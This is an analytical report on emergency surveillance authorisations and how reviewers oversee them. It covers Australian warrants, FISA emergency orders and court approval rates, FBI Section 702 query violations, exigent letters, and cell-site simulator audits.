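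The next year, none of the 743 applications was refused. If each had independently carried the previous year's refusal risk of about 1.9 percent, the chance of this would be roughly one in a million, so something other than luck must explain the drop. The eleven similar refusals may have come from a single investigation or a single strict reviewer. The police may have learned from them and stopped filing such requests, as Agency A would. The reviewers also changed, because a new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and 28 of the 42 members who could issue warrants after that date had not been eligible earlier in the year. The first explanation would be little evidence about the quality of review, the second would be reassuring and the third might be worrying, but the approval rate would be the same under all three.

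A refusal can also be a request for more information. In 2024–25 a tribunal member refused the federal police a data disruption warrant because the application lacked detail. The police added the detail and got the warrant, which allows them to alter or delete data on a suspect's computer.

Extensions are closer to after-the-fact review, because the surveillance is already running when the reviewer decides. Reviewers granted all 458 requests to extend device warrants in the two years to June 2025. But a reviewer had already approved the start of surveillance in each case, and the agencies had a reason to continue.

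There is almost no record of the emergency route in use. The version of the Act on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) provides for late approval of three kinds of emergency measure: using a surveillance device, accessing data held in a computer and disrupting such data. In the two years to June 2025, agencies used the route once, when the federal police deployed a device that combined several kinds of surveillance. The Department of Home Affairs lists this authorisation as applied for and issued, which appears to describe the senior officer's permission. It does not tell Parliament whether a judge or tribunal member later approved the measure.

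Emergency use may be this rare because police have easier options. Warrants last up to 90 days and usually cover several kinds of device, so in a long investigation police may already have the permission they need in an emergency. They can also place a tracking device with only a senior officer's written permission, as long as they do not enter premises or interfere with the inside of a vehicle without consent. They did this 21 times in 2024–25, and the law does not require a judge to review these uses afterwards. Officers may apply for a warrant by telephone or email when they cannot apply in person, but nobody did in either year.

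The government's 2004 bill gave agencies two working days to ask for approval after using a surveillance device in an emergency. A parliamentary committee recommended 48 hours instead, according to *Surveillance Devices Bills 2004*, a page by the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, and the Act now sets that limit. If police switch on a device late on a Friday, the deadline is therefore Sunday rather than Tuesday.

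The Commonwealth Ombudsman inspects agencies' records under the Act and reports every six months. The International Ombudsman Institute's *The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report about agencies' use of surveillance devices* summarises inspections from the second half of 2023. The Ombudsman judged that all four agencies inspected had a maturing or mature compliance culture, but told the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission to review stored material immediately and destroy whatever it should not have kept. The commission had said the review could take up to seven years. Reviewers had approved all 41 of its applications for device warrants in the two years to June 2024, so the problem did not show in its approval rate. The criticism did not concern emergency use, and there were no emergency authorisations in 2023–24, so there was little or nothing of that kind to inspect.

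### Would a judge decide differently afterwards?

Agency C's advantage comes from choosing what to submit. Judges may also treat the same file more leniently when they see it after the search. Oren Bar-Gill and Barry Friedman make this argument about American criminal courts in *Taking Warrants Seriously* (2012). The main remedy there for an illegal search is exclusion, meaning the court refuses to hear the evidence police found. A judge deciding whether to exclude evidence usually knows that the defendant had the drugs or the gun, and is reluctant to let a guilty person go. Bar-Gill and Friedman call this "ex post bias".

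Bar-Gill and Friedman consider the other remedies no better. Victims of illegal searches can seldom win damages, partly because officials have immunity. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that a man whom the government had detained on a pretext could not sue the Attorney General for damages. The rules on searches are also vague, so officers often can't tell in advance what a court will accept. Law normally prefers to deal with harm after it happens, because this saves effort and lets courts judge what occurred. Warrants are an exception. Bar-Gill and Friedman credit the legal scholar William Stuntz with explaining in 1991 that this is because exclusion and damages work poorly. They go further than Stuntz and want police to obtain a warrant whenever there is time.

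The experiment by Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich counts against the simplest version of the hindsight argument, since judges who knew what a search had found ruled on probable cause much like judges who did not. It is weaker evidence against Bar-Gill and Friedman, who are mainly concerned with the consequences of ruling against the police, because no real offender goes free in a hypothetical case. Judges reviewing an emergency use also decide whether the officers could have waited, which the experiment did not test. That decision is closer to negligence than to probable cause because it concerns whether people acted reasonably under pressure, and knowing the outcome did bias judges in the negligence experiment. Hindsight may therefore distort the decision on urgency more than the decision on suspicion, but no experiment on emergency surveillance has tested this.

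Some of the reasons for leniency in criminal courts apply less to a judge who reviews an emergency use the next day. The police may lose some data if the judge refuses authorisation, but refusal does not by itself acquit anyone. A criminal court also sees mainly the searches that found something, whereas the reviewing judge should see all emergency uses, including those that found nothing. That requires agencies to submit their failures, and an agency that behaves like C is likely to omit those first. Its judge will then see the same one-sided selection as a criminal court.

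Other pressures on a reviewer are the same before and after the fact. Only the police are heard, and the same officers return to the same judges. *Unwarranted Warrants?* cites a 1979 survey in which some American judges and magistrates felt that they should generally issue a warrant because the police knew the facts best. Utah's judges eventually approved 98 percent of advance applications, so late review could not be much more lenient, at least as measured by approval rates.

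Timing probably affects the police more than the judge. Bar-Gill and Friedman argue that even a careless judge does some good, because officers who must write down their reasons before a search sometimes realise that the reasons are poor. They cite Pittsburgh, where a legal settlement forced the police to report their searches under strict rules. Searches fell sharply, and crime rates did not seem to change meaningfully. This is one city, and other reforms under the settlement may have contributed.

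They also argue that technology has reduced the number of cases in which police cannot wait for a warrant. Police in Florida have used Skype to get a judge's permission for blood tests, and some states have stationed judges at drink-driving checkpoints. Utah built its electronic system after the state's Supreme Court excused officers who had taken blood without a warrant because the alcohol would have disappeared before they could get one. The median review now takes three minutes, which makes that excuse much harder to use, although the officer still has to write the affidavit and the judge still has to open it.

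Bar-Gill and Friedman suggest that when police cannot wait for a judge, much of the benefit of prior approval would remain if officers recorded what they were doing and why before they acted. Australia's emergency record need not include reasons, although the senior officer could add a sentence of explanation in about a minute.

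## Emergency orders under US foreign intelligence law

American agencies that want to tap the phone of a suspected foreign spy in the United States normally need an order from a secret court. Congress created this Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven judges from the federal district courts. To get an order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone, account or place the government wants to monitor. The judge usually hears only the government's side.

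The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision (Department of Justice, 2026). FISA therefore has an emergency route.

### A week to apply

The Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General may approve surveillance without an order after reasonably determining that it has to start before officials could get one with due diligence, and that the facts would justify an order. The Attorney General or a designee must inform one of the court's judges at the time. The judge cannot veto the surveillance, but the court can then notice if no application arrives. The EU AI Act does not require this notice to a judge.

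The government must apply for a court order as soon as practicable and within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when officials have the information they wanted, the court refuses or the seven days end, whichever comes first. An application filed on the last afternoon therefore needs a decision the same day if the surveillance is to continue. American criminal wiretap law sets no time limit on emergency surveillance while an application is pending.

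If no order follows, the government may not use what it collected, or evidence derived from it, in any court or other official proceeding. Officials also may not use information about a "US person" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) in any other way without that person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. These restrictions apply whether the court refused the application or officials never filed one. They cover more derived material than the AI Act does, but agencies may still use information about foreigners for intelligence purposes. The Attorney General, who approved the surveillance, also assesses whether officials obey the restrictions.

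The judge must notify any US person named in an unsuccessful application, and may notify others affected by the surveillance. The judge can postpone the notice for ninety days if the government shows good cause. If the government then shows good cause again, the court must drop the notice, so a citizen whom the FBI wiretapped for a week without justification might never find out.

The deadline was originally 24 hours. Congress extended it to 72 hours in December 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Officials had argued that a day was too short to prepare an application that needs legal review, a senior official's certification and the Attorney General's signature.

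Congress extended the deadline to seven days in 2008, after a larger dispute. The *New York Times* had revealed in December 2005 that President George W. Bush was letting the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept communications between suspected foreign terrorists and people in the United States without court orders. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, calls this a clear violation of FISA in her Senate testimony, Goitein (2026). Critics asked why the government had not used the emergency route. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales answered that lawyers at the NSA and the Justice Department, and then he himself, had to be satisfied that a case met FISA's standard before surveillance could start. The 2008 law kept that requirement. It gave officials more time for the paperwork afterwards, but it also let unreviewed surveillance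 last seven times as long as in 1978.

### Emergency uses are counted, but not in public

The government used the emergency route heavily after September 11. Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators in March 2003 that there had been more than 170 emergency authorisations, over three times the total for the 23 years before the attacks. The terrorist threat probably explains much of the increase, but the deadline had also tripled, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

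The government still counts emergency cases separately, but only for Congress. The U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to report twice a year to the intelligence and judiciary committees on the number of emergency uses and the number of later orders approving or denying them. The committees can then see whether any emergency use went without a decision. The reports also cover a rule, added in 2015, that lets an agency keep monitoring for up to 72 hours when a foreigner under surveillance enters the United States, if a gap would endanger life.

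Outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate for emergency surveillance because the public reports do not count it separately. The Justice Department's yearly letter gives the number of people targeted, without separating those whose surveillance began in an emergency. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must list applications granted, modified and denied, but has no emergency category. Neither count included the FBI's emergency letters to phone companies.

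Secrecy does not seem to require withholding the yearly total of emergency wiretaps. Since 2024 the FBI has had to publish how often it uses an emergency exception to the approval rule for batch searches, which run many searches of stored intelligence data at once. The figure for 2025 was zero. A wiretap total would reveal about as little about any particular investigation.

### The "rubber stamp" dispute

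Between 1979 and 2012 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved almost 34,000 applications and refused eleven. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked secret documents about US surveillance in June 2013, critics cited these figures as proof that the court was a rubber stamp. James Robertson, a former judge on the court, said its judges had often sent back flawed applications. But he also thought someone should argue against the government, because a judge should hear both sides.

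Conor Clarke, a legal scholar, argued in 2014 that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's high approval rate proved very little. The government knows the court's standard, appears before it constantly and chooses which cases to submit, so it has little reason to file an application it expects to lose. Judges in ordinary criminal cases, who also hear only from the government, approve wiretaps at similar rates. If Clarke is right, critics cannot infer from the approval rate that the court's review is lax, but his argument does not show that the review is careful.

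Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, offered better evidence in October 2013. Over three months, the court had found that its questions or actions led to substantive changes in what the government submitted or was allowed to do 24.4 percent of the time. This shows that judges and their legal staff were reading applications closely enough to object to some of them, but not whether the changes protected the people under surveillance or whether the court missed problems in the other three-quarters.

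The court's yearly reports now include changes made before the government files its final application:

| Year | Proposed applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Share changed or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 | 21% |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 | 29% |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 | 25% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% |

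The figures for 2016 to 2018 cover every kind of application, including those for phone-logging devices and business records, while the 2025 row covers only electronic surveillance and physical searches, so the last column does not show a like-for-like trend. Volume did fall, however. The annual transparency report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2026), gives 278 orders based on probable cause in 2025, down from 342 in 2024. The 2025 orders covered an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were US persons.

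The Justice Department's count for 2025 shows little resistance from the court, unlike the court's own count. Both are accurate, but the department counts only final applications, so those the government withdrew or rewrote after hearing that the court would not grant them do not appear as failures. Of the 254 final applications, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court granted all 250 and modified only eight.

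The government has since published two refusals from 2025 that the court made on substantive grounds. In January, the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities involved. In February, it rejected a plan to collect intelligence on the drug trade because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect information about Americans strictly enough. It approved an amended version in April.

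These changes are worth less in an emergency case, because the government may already have spent days doing what the judge then rules out.

### What the judges could not see

The court depends on the government for its facts. In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 applications related to major terrorist attacks. The FBI responded in 2001 with the "Woods procedures", which require agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application.

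The best-known failure involved Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four different judges approved an original application and three renewals to surveil him. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found seventeen significant errors or omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had given it information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It had overstated the record of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports it relied on. After interviewing Steele's main source, it also left out the source's statements that contradicted those reports.

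An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the other agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause.

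The court authorised the surveillance in advance in all four cases. The judges had as much time as they wanted, and the court's staff had questioned the government about the first application, but nobody at the court could have known about a document the FBI had left out. An emergency application has the same weakness, and officials have at most a week to prepare it.

The inspector general then checked whether Page's case was unusual. The office asked for the Woods files for 29 applications from eight FBI field offices, and the FBI could not find four of them. In March 2020 the office reported apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25 applications, averaging about twenty each. The government reviewed the 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court. It considered four of them material but maintained that none undermined the court's findings of probable cause.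 The final audit, in September 2021, found that the Woods file was missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications approved between January 2015 and March 2020.

On the government's account, agents were often careless but did not mislead the court on anything decisive. The audit could not establish whether that was true, because it only compared the statements in an application with the documents behind them. This method can find a wrong date or an unsupported claim, but not a fact that agents left out, which was the most serious problem in Page's case. To find omissions, somebody has to review the whole investigation, as the inspector general did for Page, and no auditor can do that for hundreds of cases a year.

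Congress tightened the rules in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. Officials must now certify that every application is accurate and complete, and must include any information they know of that might clear the target. When the government asks to extend surveillance of a US person, the judge who handled the original application must generally decide. These rules improve the file the judge relies on, but the judge still cannot check it against the FBI's own records.

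### FBI searches of data already collected

Section 702, a separate FISA program that Congress added in 2008, has produced the most detailed compliance record of any American surveillance power. It lets agencies collect from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad. The court approves the categories of intelligence and the general procedures once a year, but not the individual targets, of whom there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search its share of the data, without a warrant, for an American's name, phone number or email address.

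The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2023) told Congress that it had listed the balance between national security and civil liberties among the department's main challenges every year since 2006. The record of these searches helps explain why. FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, looking for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and donors to a congressional campaign, according to the encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. In April 2022 the court called the compliance problems "persistent and widespread". *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a paper by the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports that the court also noted that FBI staff, including some managers, had defended searches that Justice Department reviewers found to be violations.

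From 2018 to 2024, the FBI needed a court order before it read Section 702 data about Americans in certain criminal investigations. According to Goitein, it never complied. Because the FBI submitted no applications, the court had no record of these uses, and auditors discovered the violations.

The number of searches fell from 2,964,643 in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The 2021 figure is misleading because about 1.9 million of those searches were checks for potential victims of foreign hackers. The FBI had also tightened its own rules before Congress acted, for instance by excluding Section 702 data from searches by default.

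The 2024 law went further by requiring FBI staff to write down a reason for each search for a US person and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer beforehand. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The number of FBI searches for US persons fell to 5,518 in the year to November 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 the next year, which ODNI describes as a slight increase.

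The remaining searches also seem to follow the rules more closely. In a 2026 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) concluded that requiring approval in advance had helped to reduce violations. It put the FBI's compliance with the latest rules at 98.5 percent, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. At that rate, a year with 7,413 searches would include about 110 violations. The board also worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches. President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, so the report did not come from the bipartisan board that Congress designed. But DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) also found fewer violations, though Goitein notes that the inspector general's office thought it too soon to conclude that the problem was over.

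### The searches that nobody counted

These figures leave out searches made with the "Advanced Filter Function" in the FBI's system, which let staff pick a case number or an account from a menu and review the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department found that choosing a person from the menu ran a new search of the raw data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Sorting the results of an already approved search would have needed no further approval.

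The FBI had not treated these selections as searches, so staff did not need to give reasons or get approval, and auditors had no list to inspect. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024 and told the court, but spent months deciding whether its results counted as searches. The FBI did not disable it until early 2025. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the totals for 2024 and 2025, the two lowest, are therefore incomplete, and that those for earlier years may be too. The compliance rate also leaves out unrecorded searches, so the improvement may be smaller than reported.

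The same thing could happen under the AI Act. If police software let officers sort recorded footage by face, and its developer had classed this as a display option, officers could search for a person without creating a record that a reviewing body or auditor would see.

In March 2026 the court issued an opinion that is still secret. According to newspaper reports summarised by the Brennan Center for Justice, the court found that the FBI had used another tool similar to the filter, apparently with the Justice Department's agreement, and that the NSA and CIA had also used such tools. Wyden (2026), a letter from Senator Ron Wyden to his colleagues, says the opinion describes serious abuses that affect Americans' rights. Wyden has long criticised the program, but he has access to the opinion. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, from both parties, also asked the government to publish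 it.

### Section 702 after its June 2026 deadline

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. Collection continues because the law keeps existing approvals in force until they end, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court approved another year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

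Supporters want to renew the program before a new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects the next Congress to insist on a very different law. Congress had not settled the matter by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

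The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search foreign intelligence data for information about Americans. Wyden and more than 25 civil society groups want one, because the FBI now approves all these searches itself. According to ODNI, about 3,900 of the FBI's search terms in 2025 concerned US persons who were targets or subjects of an investigation, and agents could presumably show probable cause for some of them. Another 786 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned, such as a possible hacking victim. A judge could not issue an ordinary warrant because someone may be a victim, so a workable rule would need an exception for consent or for protective searches, and probably its own emergency procedure.

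If Congress does nothing before 17 March, the government will generally need an individual order under the original FISA rules for each foreigner whose communications it wants from an American company. The court issued 278 probable-cause orders in 2025, while Section 702 had almost 350,000 targets. Many of those targets would not meet the probable-cause standard, and the agencies could monitor some of the others by collecting abroad, where FISA mostly does not apply. For urgent cases that still needed an order, officials would have to use the seven-day emergency route, and the public would not learn how often they used it.

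## Emergency phone tracking and records in the US: orders that never followed

When the Attorney General approves emergency surveillance under FISA, a judge learns of it at the start and can notice if no application follows. American law requires no such notice when investigators obtain phone records or track a phone in an emergency. Inspectors general have examined one case of each, and in both they found that officials often never did the paperwork that was supposed to follow.

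### The FBI's exigent letters

Phone companies keep records of who called whom, when and for how long. In the early 2000s the FBI had three main lawful ways to get them. In a criminal case, it could use a grand jury subpoena, which prosecutors issue. In an investigation of international terrorism or espionage, a senior FBI official could sign a national security letter, a written demand certifying that the records were relevant. In an emergency, a company could hand over records voluntarily if it reasonably believed that someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury. None of these allowed the FBI to get records immediately and send a legal demand later.

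The FBI did so anyway, using what it called exigent letters. The practice began in its New York office after the September 11 attacks, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). A phone company had placed an analyst in the office to search the company's records. At first, prosecutors working in the same building supplied subpoenas quickly. After they moved out, an FBI supervisor signed the first exigent letter in November 2002 as a "placeholder" for a subpoena. The New York office did send the subpoenas it had promised in these early letters.

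In 2003 the practice spread to a new unit at FBI headquarters, the Communications Analysis Unit, where employees of three phone companies worked alongside agents. Most of the unit's letters cited exigent circumstances and stated that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to a prosecutor's office, which would serve them as quickly as possible. Fine (2010) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena, and that many of the letters did not concern an emergency.

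A national security letter needed four levels of approval, including a lawyer's, but an exigent letter needed only one signature, usually from a supervisory agent who had no authority to sign a national security letter. Phone company employees sometimes drafted the exigent letters and passed them to agents to sign, and one had put an icon on his computer desktop to produce them faster. FBI staff also asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers by email, by phone and on post-it notes. In "sneak peeks", they asked a company employee to check whether a number had any interesting calls, or looked at the records on the employee's screen.

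National security letters do not need a judge's approval (Associated Press, 2014), and neither do grand jury subpoenas, so the exigent letters are not evidence of how strictly judges review emergency requests. They show what can happen when officials already have the data and only a promise obliges them to justify obtaining it.

### How often nothing followed

The inspector general's first count, published in March 2007, found at least 739 exigent letters between March 2003 and December 2005, covering about 3,000 phone numbers. The fuller investigation, published in 2010, attributed 722 letters to the headquarters unit between March 2003 and November 2006 and found 798 across the FBI. Even that total is probably too low, because one New York supervisor thought he had signed at least 50 or 60 letters and investigators could find only 19 of them.

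The FBI later searched its files for any legal demand to support these exigent letters, whether issued before or after it got the records. The letters listed 2,222 different phone numbers, excluding those that also appeared in the blanket letters described below. The FBI found a subpoena, national security letter or other legal demand for 865 of these numbers (39 percent) and none for the other 61 percent.

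The 39 percent figure is probably too high, because the numbers left out were mostly ones for which the phone companies were still waiting for paperwork in 2006. The demands the FBI did find had usually been issued late. Incomplete figures from the wider review, which included the blanket letters, show that staff issued 1,147 of 1,348 subpoenas and national security letters after the fact, counting one for each phone number.

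Some exigent letters helped the FBI assess serious terrorist threats, and the unit worked under heavy pressure from senior officials. But agents disagreed about what "exigent" meant. Some understood it as a threat to life, while others applied it to any high-priority matter or to a request from somebody important. In one large counterterrorism operation, the unit requested records on more than 400 phone numbers, almost all without even an exigent letter. When FBI lawyers later drafted a memorandum to justify the requests, the head of the investigating team refused to let them describe the requests as urgent.

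After the first report, the FBI argued that the emergency exception for voluntary disclosure might have covered the letters. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did not accept this as a general defence. The officials who knew the practice best said they had not relied on the exception at the time. The exception also depends on what the phone company believes. The companies' employees usually knew nothing about the case and assumed it was urgent. One company eventually required agents to endorse a stamped statement of the legal test before it released records.

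The FBI did not need the letters in a real emergency, because an agent could have described the danger to the company and asked for the records, without a subpoena afterwards. In any other case, the letters were unlawful. Using them let agents avoid deciding whether there was an emergency.

### Covering the past with blanket letters

The headquarters unit kept no copies of its exigent letters and no reliable list of the subpoenas it owed. It relied on the phone companies to keep track, and by mid-2006 it owed paperwork for more than 900 numbers.

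FBI lawyers had known about the practice since late 2004. They did not stop it, and began helping to issue national security letters for records the FBI already had. In April 2005 one of them advised the unit that it could use an exigent letter when a request could not wait for a national security letter. She did not see an exigent letter until May 2006. She then changed the wording to promise a national security letter instead of a subpoena, and told the unit to use the new version.

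On 17 May 2006, the same lawyer told investigators from the inspector general's office about the exigent letters in an interview. The next day a supervisor in the unit asked two of the phone companies to list every request that still lacked a legal demand. He put one company's list of 192 numbers into a single national security letter, which a senior counterterrorism official signed. The letter was dated 12 May, but the official signed it after 23 May. The supervisor recalled that his chief had seemed "quite giddy about getting the books cleared up".

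Between May and October 2006 the FBI issued eleven of these blanket letters. Three covered the general backlog of 927 numbers, and eight covered two large counterterrorism operations. All eleven were defective:

- The law does not allow the FBI to issue a national security letter for records it already has.
- None came with the memorandum that FBI policy requires, explaining how each number related to an investigation.
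- None disclosed that the companies had already been searching for the records at the FBI's request, and in many cases had handed them over.
- Some covered numbers from cases in which the FBI may not use these letters at all. In the largest backlog letter, which listed 700 numbers, these included investigations of bank robbery, arson and securities fraud.

The blanket letters hid the lack of review better than a missing subpoena would have, because a signed letter listing 700 numbers looks like approval to an auditor. Anyone who checked in 2007 only whether each number had a national security letter would have found one for all of these, even though no official had considered them individually.

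### What the FBI kept and what it deleted

From late 2006 to April 2009, the FBI reviewed all 4,379 numbers in the exigent and blanket letters to decide which records to keep. Reviewers first looked for an existing legal demand. If they found none, they asked whether the number had been relevant to an open national security investigation at the time and was relevant to one at the time of the review. If so, the FBI issued a new national security letter and kept the records. If not, reviewers asked whether the original facts would have justified voluntary disclosure in an emergency, and deleted the records if they would not have.

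| Result of the review | Numbers in exigent letters only | Numbers in blanket letters |
|---|---|---|
| Kept: existing legal demand | 865 | 540 |
| Kept: new national security letter | 765 | 1,035 |
| Kept: facts fitted the emergency exception | 57 | 90 |
| Deleted | 404 | 335 |
| No records in FBI databases | 131 | 157 |
| Total | 2,222 | 2,157 |

The FBI kept records for about three-quarters of the numbers. The inspector general called the method reasonable in the circumstances, but it was generous to the FBI. The FBI kept the records for the largest group of numbers because it wrote new letters years after it got them. It also accepted three of its own blanket letters as valid, which accounts for 441 of the 540 numbers in the first row of the last column.

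Only 147 numbers passed the review on the ground that there had been an emergency. The FBI objects that this understates the number of real emergencies, because reviewers considered that question last. That is a fair point, but the FBI also conceded that the unit's poor records made the emergency exception hard to rely on. An agency needs a note from the time to prove an emergency years later, and the unit had seldom written one.

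Some of the records had reached the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before they were deleted. Investigators checked 37 applications to the court that mentioned numbers connected with the letters, and found five false statements in four sworn declarations. In each, an agent told the court that information came from a national security letter when the FBI had obtained it some other way, such as by an exigent letter or a spoken request. As in Carter Page's case, the judges had no way of knowing that the statements were false. The Justice Department considered the errors immaterial but reported them to the court.

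During an investigation into a leak of classified information, an FBI agent used an exigent letter to get phone records of *Washington Post* and *New York Times* reporters without the Attorney General's approval, which regulations required. The records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until the inspector general's investigators found them. The FBI told the reporters in August 2008, and they would probably never have known without the inspector general's investigation.

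### What happened to those responsible

The Justice Department's public corruption prosecutors reviewed the evidence and declined to prosecute anyone. The inspector general blamed every level of the FBI, from the agents who signed false statements to the senior officials who had set up the unit without rules or training. Agents told investigators that they had inherited the practice or thought somebody else had approved the letters. Some said they had never read the letters closely. A few had complained to the unit's first chief, who told them to carry on.

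The inspector general left discipline to the FBI, which was still considering it when Fine testified in April 2010. By then several of the officials he had criticised had resigned or retired, including the unit's first chief and the head of the FBI's national security law branch.

The FBI ended its use of exigent letters with a ban in March 2007, and the phone companies' employees had moved out of its offices by January 2008. An agent who wants voluntary disclosure in an emergency now needs approval from a senior supervisor, and the file must record the emergency and the approval. The FBI also built a computer system that sends each national security letter through legal and supervisory review. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014) found that compliance improved substantially in 2008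 and 2009, and credited the system with much of the improvement. A summary from the same office reports that the government had by then fully carried out eight of the thirteen recommendations on exigent letters.

These changes rest mostly on internal rules, and the legal limits may have loosened since. In January 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that phone companies could lawfully give the FBI certain call records voluntarily, without a legal demand or an emergency. The type of record is blacked out in the public version of the inspector general's report. The FBI had raised this argument only after reading a draft of the report. It told the inspector general that it had no current plans to use the full power and would brief Congress before doing so.

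### Cell-site simulators and the 48-hour rule

The exigent letters involved no judge at any stage, but federal agents must involve one when they use a cell-site simulator. The device imitates a phone mast, so nearby phones connect to it and send it their identifying numbers. By measuring the signal from several places, officers can trace a phone to a particular car or building. The device also picks up the identifying numbers of other phones in range, most of which belong to people with no connection to the case.

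The Department of Homeland Security treats the simulator as a phone-logging device, which brings it under 18 USC 3125 and related provisions. Since 2015, department policy has also required a search warrant except in exigent circumstances. In those circumstances, an agent can skip the warrant but still needs a court order under the phone-logging law.

Officers must normally get a court order first. The statute lets a designated senior official approve an earlier start only when there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury, an organised-crime conspiracy, an immediate threat to national security or an ongoing serious attack on a computer. As with other phone-logging devices, the use must end after 48 hours without an order, or sooner if officers have found what they wanted or a judge refuses the order. An officer who knowingly fails to apply for an order within 48 hours faces a fine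 or up to a year in prison.

This is an unusually strong sanction. Neither the EU AI Act's rule on urgent facial recognition nor the Australian emergency procedure makes it a crime not to request authorisation. But the sanction is hard to apply, because the federal prosecutors who would have to bring the charge also file the applications. The duty to stop does little either, since a search for a phone may be over in an afternoon. Once officers have found the phone, they gain nothing by applying for the order, and the statute does not require courts to exclude the evidence if they don't apply.

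### What the 2023 audit found

In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published an audit of simulator use in 2020 and 2021 by the Secret Service and the investigations branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The auditors found that when the agencies used simulators in exigent circumstances, they did not always get the court orders that the law and their own policy required.

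The inspector general gave two causes. The first was that the department's policies said too little about working with other police forces in an emergency. For example, county detectives looking for an armed kidnapper might ask the Secret Service to bring a simulator. If the policy doesn't say who must get the order, the detectives may assume that the federal agents will, because the device is theirs, while the agents assume that the detectives will, because it is their case.

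The second cause was confusion between the policy's "exigent circumstances" and the statute's "emergency". The policy's term is broader. It can cover the pursuit of a fugitive or the risk that someone will destroy evidence, even if nobody is in danger. An agent chasing a fugitive wanted for fraud may have exigent circumstances, which remove the need for a warrant, but no emergency that the statute lists. That agent needs the phone-logging order before switching on the device, so applying the next day would be too late.

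Both causes suggest carelessness more than concealment. A judge has little power to refuse an application for a phone-logging order, because the law requires only that a government lawyer certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation. The agents would almost certainly have got the orders, so they had little reason to hide the cases from a judge. Either way, the result was the same for the people whose phones the device detected.

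The public version of the audit redacts the number of cases without an order, so readers can tell that agencies failed to get orders but not whether this happened in a few cases or most of them. Publishing a two-year total seems unlikely to help criminals avoid the device.

One of the auditors' six recommendations is that the Secret Service introduce controls to make simulator users distinguish between exigent circumstances under the policy and emergencies under the statute. That recommendation remains open, so the confusion may persist, although it is also possible that the agency has acted and the inspector general has not yet accepted the evidence.

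### How the missing requests came to light

Better judges would not have fixed either failure, because judges cannot refuse requests they never receive. An approval rate would not have revealed the missing requests either, just as it did not for the hypothetical Agency C.

The agencies' own reporting did not reveal the problem either. FBI field offices reported 26 possible violations among more than 143,000 national security letter requests between 2003 and 2005. The inspector general's staff found almost as many in a sample of 77 case files, and the FBI had reported none of those. The FBI's director and general counsel said they did not learn until late 2006 that the headquarters unit was obtaining records without proper legal demands.

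In both cases, it took outside inspectors to find the failure. Congress had ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review national security letters, and the exigent letters came up in an interview during that review. Auditors found the simulator cases by going through individual investigations and looking for the order each one needed.

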